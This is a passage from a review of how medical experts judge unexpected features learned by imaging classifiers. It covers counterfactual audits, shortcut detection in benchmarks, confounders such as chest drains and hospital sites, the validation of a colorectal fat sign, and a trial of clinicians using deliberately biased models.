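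Neither comparison measures agreement on whether a feature is valid. The blinded readings established what had changed between the images. The team then judged whether those changes were medically relevant, using the literature and dermatologists' opinions. A second pair of dermatologists might well have described the same changes but judged the relevance of some differently.

### Features that stayed undecided

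The researchers call the classifiers' dependence on colour balance almost certainly undesirable and attribute it to differences in how clinics took or processed the images. They are much less certain about the skin around the lesion, and describe the medical relevance of several features there as debatable.

Grooves in the skin may indicate where on the body a lesion is, how old the patient is or how much sun the skin has had. All of these bear on the risk of melanoma, so skin texture could be a valid sign even though no guideline mentions it. In one case, the lack of a net-like texture contributed to Scanoma classifying a benign lesion as malignant. That error doesn't rule out texture as a valid sign, since valid signs cause errors too. The audit doesn't establish whether the association would hold at other hospitals, or whether a doctor would want a classifier to infer a patient's age from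 skin texture.

Hair raises the same problem, because it may also show where the lesion is. The Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), a university news article about the audit, gives hair and pink skin as examples of noise. That is probably right for pink skin, but for hair it is a stronger claim than the paper makes.

New evidence can change an undecided verdict. In 2023 the team knew of no literature establishing any of the background features as common diagnostic signs. The thesis makes an exception for brown spots, which can be sun damage, and cites a study that found such damage more often around melanomas than around benign moles. Suppressing the spots as a shortcut in 2023 might have removed a useful clue.

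Redness, or erythema, shows why a feature's name may not be enough to judge whether a model uses it validly. A pink rim around a lesion is associated with melanoma, but also with irritated benign growths. ModelDerm missed one melanoma, and its malignant copy of that image had more redness, but the redness was not distributed like the rim. The classifier may have been using a relevant feature in the wrong way, which a reviewer limited to "valid" or "shortcut" would have no good way to record.

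### Checking the readings, and what they miss

The generator could have misled the dermatologists, so DeGrave and colleagues tested one finding without it. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images mathematically and recorded how the predictions changed. Pinker images received more benign predictions from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma, consistent with the dermatologists' readings. This is strong evidence that the classifiers respond to an overall tint. The researchers couldn't test most other features this way because no available technique could reliably add, for example, an atypical pigment network without changing anything else.

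Darker surrounding skin shifted the classifiers' predictions towards malignant. The darkening could reflect a darker skin tone or dimmer lighting. Altering brightness directly gave results that varied considerably with the method, so the team could not separate the two explanations.

The audit's main weakness for rare valid strategies is that its sample may contain few or no examples of them. The researchers say the audit gives limited information about features that rarely appear in the images, such as sutures. If a feature matters in 1% of cases, 100 images will contain one example on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. The parallel ridge pattern would be rarer still. If a fifth of the 100 dermoscopic images were melanomas and 4% of those showed the pattern, the expected number of examples would be 0.8. A generator could in theory draw the pattern on other images, but ridges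 from the sole of a foot would look unrealistic on a back, and the training penalises unrealistic images.

The summary chart also ranks features by how often readers noted them, so even a rare sign that appeared would be near the bottom. Outlier detectors have the opposite bias, favoring unusual cases. A detector could choose the unusual predictions, and blinded dermatologists could then read counterfactual images made from those, but DeGrave and colleagues did not try this combination. The generator would still need enough examples of the rare sign to draw it properly.

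### A panel for eight prediction tasks

*Explaining counterfactual images* (Lang, Traynis and Liu, 2023), a commentary on the dermatology audit, also recommends using physicians' expertise to find meaningful features in such images. All three writers had worked on a Google audit that used a different kind of generator and a broader group of experts, *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023).

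The eight tasks covered three types of image:

- **Photographs of the outside of the eye:** cataract, low haemoglobin, and raised HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar.
- **Photographs of the retina:** high blood pressure, smoking and self-reported sex.
- **Chest X-rays:** any abnormality, and race or ethnicity.

Clinicians aren't trained to make some of these predictions from such images, so they have no established list of signs to compare with the model's. The researchers first trained a classifier for each task and continued only if it scored roughly 0.8 or more on unseen images. With a lower score, they would have had little reason to think it had learned anything worth explaining.

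They then trained a generator called StylEx to reproduce the images along with the classifier's predictions. StylEx represents each image as a list of numbers, many of which control a single visible attribute. The researchers raised and lowered each number by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation and recorded the effect on the prediction. For each class, they kept the attributes that moved the prediction by more than 0.15 in the most images. Experts then saw example images in which only one attribute changed. In the dermatology audit, by contrast, several features could change in the same pair, and the readers had to separate them.

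This selection also favours common attributes. An attribute that matters in 1% of images can pass the 0.15 mark in only about 1% of images, however strongly it affects them. The researchers also discarded attributes that pushed predictions in opposite directions in different images, to avoid alterations that made images unrealistic. That filter could remove a valid sign whose meaning depends on context.

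The panel included machine-learning engineers, social scientists and a clinical specialist for each type of image (an ophthalmologist for eye images and a cardiothoracic radiologist for chest images). The specialist first proposed what the attribute was. The panel then discussed why it might help the classifier, considering the disease, the equipment, how patients were selected and social conditions. They compared their ideas with the literature and listed hypotheses for further research.

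The results fell into three groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| **Known signs** | Types of cataract, or an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray |
| **Confounders** | Eye makeup, which the classifier associated with low haemoglobin |
| **Possible new signals** | Differences in the retina between people who reported being male and female |

A confounder is something that accompanies the condition for another reason. Women tend to have lower haemoglobin than men and probably wear makeup more often, so makeup can be associated with low haemoglobin without causing it. A panel of only ophthalmologists could easily recognise the makeup but miss the social pattern that made it useful for prediction. Another confounder was underexposure in chest X-rays, which made the classifier more likely to label them "abnormal".

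The "possible new signals" group is for features that look physiologically plausible but that no study has established, which is better than treating every unfamiliar feature as an error. Lang and colleagues present the panel's explanations as hypotheses and say that the method was not designed to establish causes. Even a convincing explanation involving the retina would still need a test on other patients. The panel also reached its interpretations through discussion, so they can't be compared as independent opinions the way the dermatologists' readings can.

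### Does a counterfactual image have to look real?

Both audits depend on generators that make plausible images. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that this explains one opaque network with another. A change in the image may reflect what the classifier uses, or only what the generator has learned to draw. They argue that clinical plausibility is needed to model a disease but "is not a prerequisite for model auditing", because an audit concerns the classifier's decision. If a tiny, meaningless change switches that decision from "healthy" to "diseased", the auditor should see the change.

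Their method, which uses no generator, starts with an image that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar one that it labels diseased. A program called ReX covers parts of the diseased image in many combinations to find a minimal set of pixels sufficient for that prediction. The method then selects a small rectangle in the healthy image and moves its pixel values step by step towards the values in that set. If the prediction doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle.

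Kelly and colleagues tested two versions of an image generator on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images, all of which the classifiers had labeled negative. The better version changed the prediction while keeping the image close to the original for 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images, though the limit on how far an image could differ from the original was not the same for both collections. With looser limits on the skin images, the generators changed the prediction more often but altered the images much more. One generator also turned different originals into very similar pictures, which supports the concern that generators add patterns of their own.

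DeGrave and colleagues kept their images realistic so that dermatologists could interpret the differences. The dermatologists had to describe what had changed in medical terms, which may be impossible when the change is a rectangle of altered pixels. An unrealistic edit can also change a prediction through a weakness that real photographs never trigger. That would reveal a real weakness in the classifier but do little to explain why it called a particular patient's lesion malignant.

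Realism therefore seems worth keeping when researchers want to decide whether a feature is valid or a shortcut, provided that they check the results by other means, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the colour shift. Kelly and colleagues have the stronger case for finding out how easily a classifier can be fooled, but they leave it to future work to test whether clinicians find their images useful.

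### Judging each question separately

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 7,706 multiple-choice questions used to test models on medical images. The questions came from six collections. They did not examine any model's internal features. They define a shortcut as a signal that helps a model choose the right answer without the kind of reasoning the question is supposed to test.

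The scores showed that an audit was needed. Averaged over 13 model configurations, accuracy was 62.6% with the complete question and still 54.0% without the image. Models that saw only the answer options got 29.7%.

Wang and colleagues sort suspected shortcuts by the strength of the evidence, in what they call an evidence ladder:

| Step | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| **Screened candidate** | A rule or a language model flags a possible cue |
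| **Supported by ablation** | Models can still answer when the researchers withhold part of the question |
| **Supported by repair** | Models behave differently after an edit that removes the cue |
| **Validated by experts** | Experts judge that the edit kept the medical content sound and weakened the shortcut |

One cue was a correct answer that was longer or more specific than the wrong ones. When the researchers edited 306 such questions to remove the difference, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. An edit can also make a question harder in other ways, so they checked which answers the models chose instead. Models chose the edited wrong answer 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong answers 2.9 points less often. This fits a response to length much better than a general increase in difficulty, though the new wording may also have made the edited answer more plausible.

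The researchers also removed arrows and other marks from 200 images. Some models' explanations often mentioned the marks, but removing them reduced those models' accuracy only slightly. An explanation that mentions a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on it.

The rule for medical devices is the most useful part of this work for deciding whether a feature is valid or spurious. A chest tube, which drains air or fluid from around the lung, is valid evidence when the question is about the tube's position, but it gives away the answer when the question is about a diagnosis that doctors must have made before inserting it. Wang and colleagues therefore judge each question separately. They add that an arrow on an image could be fine in a tool that assists doctors but wrong in a test of whether a model can search the image unaided.

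Of 1,347 candidate cases with devices or other treatment material, the audit confirmed 9 (less than 1%) as shortcut risks and left 48 borderline. Together, these make up about 4% of the candidates, so a developer who removed every image with a device would have discarded mostly sound questions. These figures don't measure the false-alarm rate of an outlier detector, because the screen selected cases for treatment material and not for unusual model behaviour. Models or rules, rather than clinicians, made many of the judgements in the audit.

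The device cases also show a limit of the ladder. Removing a tube or a metal plate from an X-ray can alter the medical content, so the researchers preferred excluding confirmed cases to editing them. Without a safe edit, they could not test whether models depended on the device.

Human reviewers checked samples of the other work:

| Sample | Result |
|---|---|
| **150 edits to answer options** | 142 medically valid, 148 at least partly improved |
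| **50 cues in patients' backgrounds, such as occupation or travel** | All 50 confirmed and valid |
| **46 edits to marked images** | 45 valid |

These results are good, but they mostly concern the quality of the edits. Eight of the 150 option edits failed the medical check, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that checking a sample can't guarantee that every unreviewed item is sound. In a separate exercise, three medical experts reviewed 100 wrong answers to decide whether the question's text had misled the model. They agreed with a language model's judgement in 92 cases, with a kappa of 0.70. Chance would have produced agreement in about 73 cases, since the experts and the language model both usually answered no.

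The researchers drew on three of the six collections to build a set of 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts. Accuracy without the image fell to 5.2%, and accuracy with the complete question was 26.6%. They call the set "shortcut-mitigated" rather than shortcut-free because some cues probably remain.

### What the experts had to decide

The experts in the three audits did quite different jobs, so their results support different conclusions.

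| | Dermatology classifiers | Eight prediction tasks | MedQA-MM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Material** | Pairs of altered images | Images with one attribute changed | Test questions and edited versions |
| **Experts' task** | Name every difference | Name the attribute and explain why it might help | Check the medical content and the effect of the edit |
| **Working method** | Independent and blinded | Group discussion | Review of samples |
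| **Best supported result** | Which features sway a classifier, and in which direction | Hypotheses about where a signal comes from | Which cues change models' scores |
| **Main gap** | Whether unfamiliar features are valid | Whether the hypotheses are true | Which internal features a model uses |

The dermatology audit gives the strongest evidence about what a classifier uses, because the readers didn't know which answer would suit the researchers. The panel was better equipped to explain a strange feature. MedQA-MM has the clearest rule for deciding what counts as a shortcut, since every question has a stated purpose, but it can't show why a model gave a particular answer. A developer with a flagged feature needs a blinded description of it first, then possible origins, and then a verdict for the intended use.

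None of the three studies tested whether experts can recognise a rare valid strategy, and research on expert error suggests we shouldn't assume they can. Testing this would require cases where the right verdict is already known.

### Plant scientists who corrected a network

Experts can also correct a model. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting with their explanations*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) did this with a network that detects disease in sugar beet leaves. Heatmaps showed that the network relied partly on areas outside the leaf, including the nutrient medium under the samples. Plant scientists marked these areas as irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the network to base its predictions on the leaf tissue.

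The leaf's edge made this correction fairly easy, because a scientist can mark everything outside the leaf without knowing exactly what the network used there. The same method wouldn't work for a colour shift across the whole image, or for a blue area inside a lesion that might be a veil.

Even in the sugar beet case, the scientists' verdict depended on what the network was for. A diseased leaf could in principle change the medium it lies on, which would make the medium informative in the laboratory. But a farmer's field has no such medium, so a network meant for use outdoors should ignore it.

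## Unexpected signals that failed and unexpected signals that held up

Experts have rejected some of the unexpected features that models used, but not all of them. In four medical cases, the feature reflected how hospitals treat patients or take X-rays. In a fifth case, pathologists learned to use the feature themselves, and in a sixth, chess grandmasters learned from a program that had taught itself the game.

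### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project on whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The models predicted each patient's risk of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model produced readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

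Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so the researchers asked them about the rule. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, which gives Caruana's account, reports that the doctors thought the pattern was probably true. Patients with asthma usually went straight to hospital, often to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that learned this pattern could recommend sending asthma patients home, even though their lower death rate depended on hospital care.

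The association was real and would be proper to use for some purposes. Caruana (2022) notes in slides for a talk that such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who receive the usual care, but a doctor choosing the care needs to know what would happen without it.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. The team still chose logistic regression for real patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network's predictions might count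 against admitting them too.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients, 10.86% of whom had died. They used a model that is about as accurate as the best alternatives but still readable:

> log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for pairs of features

Each f is a graph that a doctor can inspect and redraw. For example, suppose a patient's other features add up to −2.2, which is a 10% risk of death. An invented asthma term of −0.3 lowers the risk to 7.6%. A doctor could set the term to zero, which restores the 10%, or change it to +0.3, which raises the risk to 13%.

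The new model learned the asthma pattern again. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but they wanted further investigation before removing the terms. The predicted risk also jumped unexpectedly at age 67, perhaps because retirement changed people's activity and health insurance, and again at 86, perhaps because doctors treated the oldest patients differently. The researchers suggested training on another sample to see whether the second jump persisted. That would help rule out chance, but a jump caused by doctors' habits could persist too.

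The conclusion in the asthma case is based on what doctors knew about asthma and their own hospitals, not on an experiment. Withholding intensive care from some patients would have been unethical, and a higher score on test data would have proved nothing because the test patients had received the same care. There is still a strong case for correcting the model, since wrongly sending a patient home can be fatal.

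### Chest drains on X-rays of collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019) examined how well a classifier found pneumothorax on chest X-rays. Most of the X-rays in the pneumothorax class showed a drain, so those patients had already received treatment and were at much less risk of harm.

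The classifier's overall score was good, so the problem appeared only when the researchers measured performance separately on patients without drains, where it was far worse. In a made-up example, 80 of 100 pneumothorax X-rays show a drain. The classifier finds 76 of those 80 but only 10 of the other 20, so it finds 86% overall but only half of the patients who still need treatment.

This gap does not by itself prove that the classifier relied on the drain, because an untreated pneumothorax may also be smaller and harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence from two collections of X-rays. It reports that the model was consistently more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, for both sexes and for both positive and negative labels. The size of the pneumothorax can't explain higher confidence on X-rays that don't show one, though some of the negative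 labels may be wrong.

The labels in ChestX-ray14, a large public collection, cause a further difficulty. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that they came from radiology reports and that some images taken after treatment are labeled positive. If a drain has already removed the air, the X-ray may show the drain but no pneumothorax, and a network can match a positive label only by using the drain. The paper therefore repeats its main test on a collection in which a radiologist outlined every pneumothorax.

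A poor score on a hidden subgroup doesn't always matter to patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found differences between subgroups in bone X-rays, but thought they were unlikely to be clinically relevant because degenerative disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding. That judgement required the same kind of medical knowledge as recognising the drain problem.

### COVID-19 classifiers that failed at new hospitals

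During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, AI researchers and radiologists reported that neural networks could accurately detect the disease on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined such systems with explanation methods and found that the networks relied on confounding factors rather than on disease in the lungs. The networks failed when the researchers tested them on X-rays from new hospitals.

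DeGrave, Janizek and Lee blame how developers obtained their training data, which they call a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. If the X-rays of infected patients come from one collection and those of healthy people from another, anything that distinguishes the collections will also predict the label. The network could then predict the label from features such as the image's contrast or a printed letter, without using the lungs.

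They also warn that a network can pass a test on outside data without using the right evidence, because the new data may contain the same shortcut, as with the second clinic that copied the first's pen marks.

Another approach is to check the data for shortcuts before trusting a model trained on them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays with classifiers called detectives, each built to test for a particular shortcut. If a detective for image sharpness can separate infected from uninfected patients better than chance, sharpness is associated with the label. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but found neither in the three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts that no detective was built to test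 for.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) lists patient positioning and text annotations as other shortcuts and notes that the problem extends beyond COVID-19.

### Refried beans and knee X-rays

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* describes how Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. They deliberately chose predictions that an X-ray should not support. Dartmouth Health calls the networks' degree of success surprising. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate and the accompanying heatmaps as spurious.

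No one would expect bones to show whether a person eats refried beans, although diet could weakly affect the knees through weight. The researchers found that the networks often relied on confounding variables, such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. A network that recognises the site can predict diet if eating habits differ between sites, just as the metal token on chest X-rays helped to predict pneumonia.

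The researchers had little success removing these confounders. When they prevented a network from using one, it learned to use another that it hadn't used before. The networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. A developer who corrects one shortcut therefore can't assume that the next version will rely on the patient's anatomy.

Testing whether a model can predict something implausible is a useful control for more serious claims. Suppose a network predicts knee pain from a feature that no radiologist recognises. If it can also predict diet from the same images, both results could have the same source, and the developer should first find out how much of the accuracy comes from the site or the equipment. Hill says that for anyone using such models to discover new medical patterns, "the burden of proof just goes way up".

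### Fat beside bowel tumours

The best documented success comes from *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021). Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues trained a network to predict survival from microscope slides of stage II and III bowel cancers, without specifying which signs to use. They developed it on 3,652 cases and tested it on two further sets of 1,239 and 738, all from the Medical University of Graz in Austria. Standard features such as the tumour's depth, its spread to lymph nodes and the patient's age explained only 18% of the variation in the network's risk scores, so most of its reasoning was initially unknown.

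To find out what explained the rest, the researchers divided the tumour areas into small image patches. They sorted the patches into 200 groups using a second network, which measures how similar two images look. For each patient, they calculated how much of the tumour area belonged to each group, and used these amounts to predict the first network's scores. The groups explained 73% of the variation in these scores in one test set and 80% in the other. Three pathologists looked at examples from the ten most useful groups and described them.

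Small clusters of abnormal-looking tumour cells next to fat formed the group most strongly linked to a high risk score. The table compares the group's average score with that of some other tissue.

| Content of the patch | Average risk score |
|---|---|
| **Tumour clusters beside fat** | 2.76 |
| **Tumour inside lymph or blood vessels** | 1.03 |
| **Tumour along nerves** | 0.75 |
| **Out-of-focus areas, mostly low-grade tumour** | −0.86 |
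| **Polyps** | −0.86 |

Pathologists already knew that invasion of vessels and nerves is a bad sign, but the network gave the fat feature a much higher score than either kind of invasion. *Recent advances of pathomics in colorectal cancer diagnosis and prognosis* (2023) reports that Kather and colleagues had earlier linked fat tissue on slides to poor outcomes.

The network may have used a shortcut for the out-of-focus group, which had one of the lowest risk scores even though blur comes from preparing or scanning the slide. The group also contained mostly low-grade tumour, which is a valid reason for a low score, so the network may have used the tissue rather than the blur. Wulczyn and colleagues don't establish which it used. A network that uses one promising new sign can still rely on a shortcut elsewhere.

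The fat feature still predicted survival when the researchers repeated the analysis on tumours in the same depth category, T3. They checked this because a tumour that has passed through the muscle of the bowel wall reaches a layer containing fat, so the feature might only have measured tumour depth, which doctors already record. The amount of the feature alone also predicted five-year survival nearly as well as the whole network, with an AUC of 0.66 against 0.70 in the first test set and 0.68 against 0.69 in the second.

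People could also recognise the feature. Two pathologists judged whether it was present in each of 200 patches and were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time. Three people who were not pathologists of this kind were right between 90.0% and 95.5% of the time. This shows that the feature has a recognisable appearance, but not that a pathologist's score for a whole patient would predict survival.

### How pathologists tested the fat feature

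L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) ran that next test in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*. Pathologists learned to score the feature, and their scores separated patients by risk in an independent dataset. The researchers call this the first validation of human experts learning from machine learning in pathology. They also say the feature's biological meaning needs more study.

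Other pathologists had meanwhile described a similar sign, SARIFA, without the network's help. It requires tumour cells to touch fat cells at the edge of the tumour, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation between them. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared the two signs in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* by reviewing patches published in the Graz study. Direct contact was visible in all 25 of the most typical fat-feature patches, in about 67% of the 175 fat-feature patches overall, and in none of the 125 patches without the feature.

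The remaining patches show that the network's feature was broader than the pathologists' sign. Some had tissue or mucus between the tumour and the fat. Others had inflammation or small clusters of nerve cells that only resembled cancer. Among 138 cancers without direct contact, 32.6% (about 45 patients) had the fat feature, and these patients did not have significantly worse outcomes. Reitsam and colleagues suggest that direct contact may be what matters. That is plausible, but with so few patients, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

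There is now much more evidence for direct contact. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) combined results from seven groups of patients, 5,932 people in total. At any given time, patients with the sign died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of patients without it (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01). This figure adjusts for other known risks, though studies differed in which ones they included.

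The Graz researchers could not fully control for treatment, and some patients may have received more chemotherapy than others. The later analysis addressed part of this problem by adjusting for treatment after surgery in its largest group, 1,727 patients from the Netherlands. It also included patients from Germany, Finland and the United States, so the result does not depend on one hospital's slides.

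However, all the studies looked back at old cases, and researchers who had helped to develop the sign also carried out the combined analysis. There were too few studies to check reliably whether negative results had gone unpublished. Reitsam and colleagues ask for a prospective trial, in which pathologists would record the sign before the outcome is known.

Studies of other networks have also identified fat as a signal. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (2023) found that fat with inflammation and occasional tumour cells was the learned feature most strongly associated with spread to the lymph nodes. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) examined more than 4,000 patients in four international groups and found direct contact between tumour cells and fat more often in patients a network had rated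 high-risk.

The mechanism remains uncertain. Wulczyn and colleagues suggest several possibilities, including obesity, inflammatory bowel disease, support from fat cells, and a tendency for aggressive tumours to grow with a ragged edge. The 2024 comparison links poor survival to high activity of two genes, *FABP4* and *CD36*, that help cells handle fatty acids. This fits the idea that tumours feed on fat, but fat cells also use *FABP4*, so a sample containing more fat could show higher activity even if the tumour isn't feeding on it.

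### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues developed a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero's internal representations and looked for ones that go beyond existing human knowledge. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts. All four became better at solving such positions.

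This is good evidence that strong players can learn something from the program's concepts. But four players are too few to show much about how reliably others would learn them, and solving selected positions doesn't necessarily mean winning more games.

Chess also avoids most of the difficulties in the medical cases. AlphaZero generated its own games, so its training data had none of the accidental links between features and results that hospitals, scanners and doctors' decisions can create in medical data. The rules determine who has won, and players can test an idea in as many new games as they like. A doctor can't replay a patient's illness with a different treatment, so success in chess doesn't show that unexpected medical features are usually sound.

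### The questions that decided the cases

Reviewers should first ask whether an unexpected cue will be present when the model has to make its prediction. If the model is meant to find untreated patients, a chest drain won't be there yet. Patients have asthma before they reach the hospital, so that cue is available, but the recorded outcome depended on how doctors responded to it. Reviewers therefore also need to ask whether anyone acted on the cue before the outcome.

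The fat feature has an advantage here because doctors treated the Graz patients between 1984 and 2013, before the network had identified it, so they could not have chosen a treatment based on it. They could still have responded to something that accompanies it, such as the tumour's depth. The advantage may disappear if doctors start using the sign routinely. Patients with it might then receive stronger treatment and survive longer, and a model trained on their records could learn that contact with fat is harmless, much as the earlier models did with asthma.

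A plausible mechanism is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people can usually think of an explanation once they have seen a pattern, as with retirement and the jump in risk at 67. A mechanism can also be the reason doctors cannot use a feature, as with the asthma pattern, which had the clearest explanation of all. The fat feature predicted survival in several countries while researchers were still proposing rival explanations. A mechanism is most useful when it leads to a new prediction that could fail, for example that tumours near fat but not touching it are less dangerous.

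Testing at another site showed that the COVID-19 classifiers relied on shortcuts, but passing such a test is only convincing if the new site doesn't share the shortcut. Researchers can also adjust for confounders, but only those that somebody recorded. They could compare tumours of the same depth because pathologists had measured the depth. With the knee X-rays, blocking one confounder left others that the network could use.

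It also helps to ask whether people can learn to see the cue, because researchers can then test it without the network. When pathologists score fat on new slides by eye, for example, the result is unlikely to come from a difference in colour or sharpness that only the network can detect. This does not show that the cue is valid, since people can also learn to spot shortcuts such as chest drains. Researchers have no equivalent way to check a model that predicts from knee X-rays whether patients eat refried beans.

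### Unexpected to experts and rare in the model

A model may frequently use a feature that surprises experts. Most of the pneumothorax X-rays had a drain. Among all 200 groups, the fat feature had the strongest association with the network's scores, and the related sign of direct contact appeared in 16% to 49% of patients, depending on the study. Outlier detectors could easily have missed both the drain and the fat feature. Conversely, few melanomas show the parallel ridge pattern, but dermatologists know it well.

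None of these six cases involves an outlier detector flagging something that experts later judged valid. The fat feature comes closest, because a computer singled it out and pathologists then confirmed its value. But Wulczyn and colleagues found it by grouping similar patches and looking for the groups that best explained the network's scores. That procedure favours features that affect many patients, so this case does not show how well experts would judge a rare strategy.

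A rare sign would also take much longer to confirm. A standard approximation gives the number of deaths that a survival study needs:

> deaths needed ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / [p(1 − p) × (ln HR)²]

Here p is the share of patients with the sign, and HR is the hazard ratio, the factor by which the sign multiplies the death rate. The two numbers in the first bracket are chosen to give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance threshold. Direct contact with fat appeared in about 29% of cases and had a hazard ratio of 1.77, so a study would need about 117 deaths to have that chance of detecting its effect. If a sign with the same hazard ratio appeared in only 1% of patients, the study would need about 2,430 deaths.

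In the first Graz test set, 464 of 1,239 patients died of their cancer. At that rate, confirming the rarer sign would take about 6,500 patients, more than the seven groups in the 2026 analysis combined. A sign used in diagnosis can be checked with a biopsy instead of years of follow-up.

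## How reliable expert judgement is

When a sign is too rare to study in thousands of patients, developers may have little evidence except an expert's opinion. Researchers have measured how well doctors cope with a model that uses a shortcut, but mostly while the doctors were diagnosing patients rather than reviewing the model.

### A trial with deliberately biased models

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. It recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely three causes were: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive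 pulmonary disease.

The Hospitalist reports that the first two of the nine cases had no AI prediction and served as a baseline, the next six had one, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and the other three from a deliberately biased model. A random half of the participants also saw heatmaps of what the model had relied on.

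Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another biased model, which linked excess weight to heart failure and whose heatmaps highlighted body fat.

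The table shows how accuracy changed from the baseline of 73.0%, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each participant made nine judgements with a biased model, three for each of three patients, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per person.

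With the biased models, participants who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial found no clear benefit, though it can't rule out a benefit of several points. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the result while arguing that explanations can be counterproductive and that developers should rely on verification instead. This trial doesn't show that heatmaps made participants worse at handling a biased model, though the case for verification may still be right.

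The participants may not have known what to look for. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% didn't know models could be systematically biased, and that the researchers suggested more training or explanations in words. The shortcuts were also medically plausible, since pneumonia is more common in old age and excess weight raises the risk of heart failure. But the accuracy figures don't show whether participants found the heatmaps convincing or ignored them.

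The loss of 11.3 points is not an error rate for adjudication, because the participants weren't asked to judge the model. Reviewers with that task would probably be more suspicious, like the people in the study by Adebayo and colleagues who had been warned about shortcuts. The trial better shows what happens when a review has missed a shortcut and a hospital expects its doctors to catch it. It also couldn't measure how often experts reject a real sign, because all the planted biases were spurious.

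### Other tests of explanations

Other studies have tested related questions with different tasks, but they did not repeat the Jabbour trial. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a model's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, but the further rise to 88.5% with the heatmap was not statistically significant. In the Jabbour trial, the heatmap also added little to the standard model. Both results concern a model that was mostly helpful, so they provide little evidence about catching a faulty one.

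Another of the eight studies compared counterfactual images with two other kinds of explanation. The 118 participants, who were not medical experts, understood the counterfactual images better, were more satisfied with them and trusted them more, although more trust is an advantage only if the model is trustworthy.

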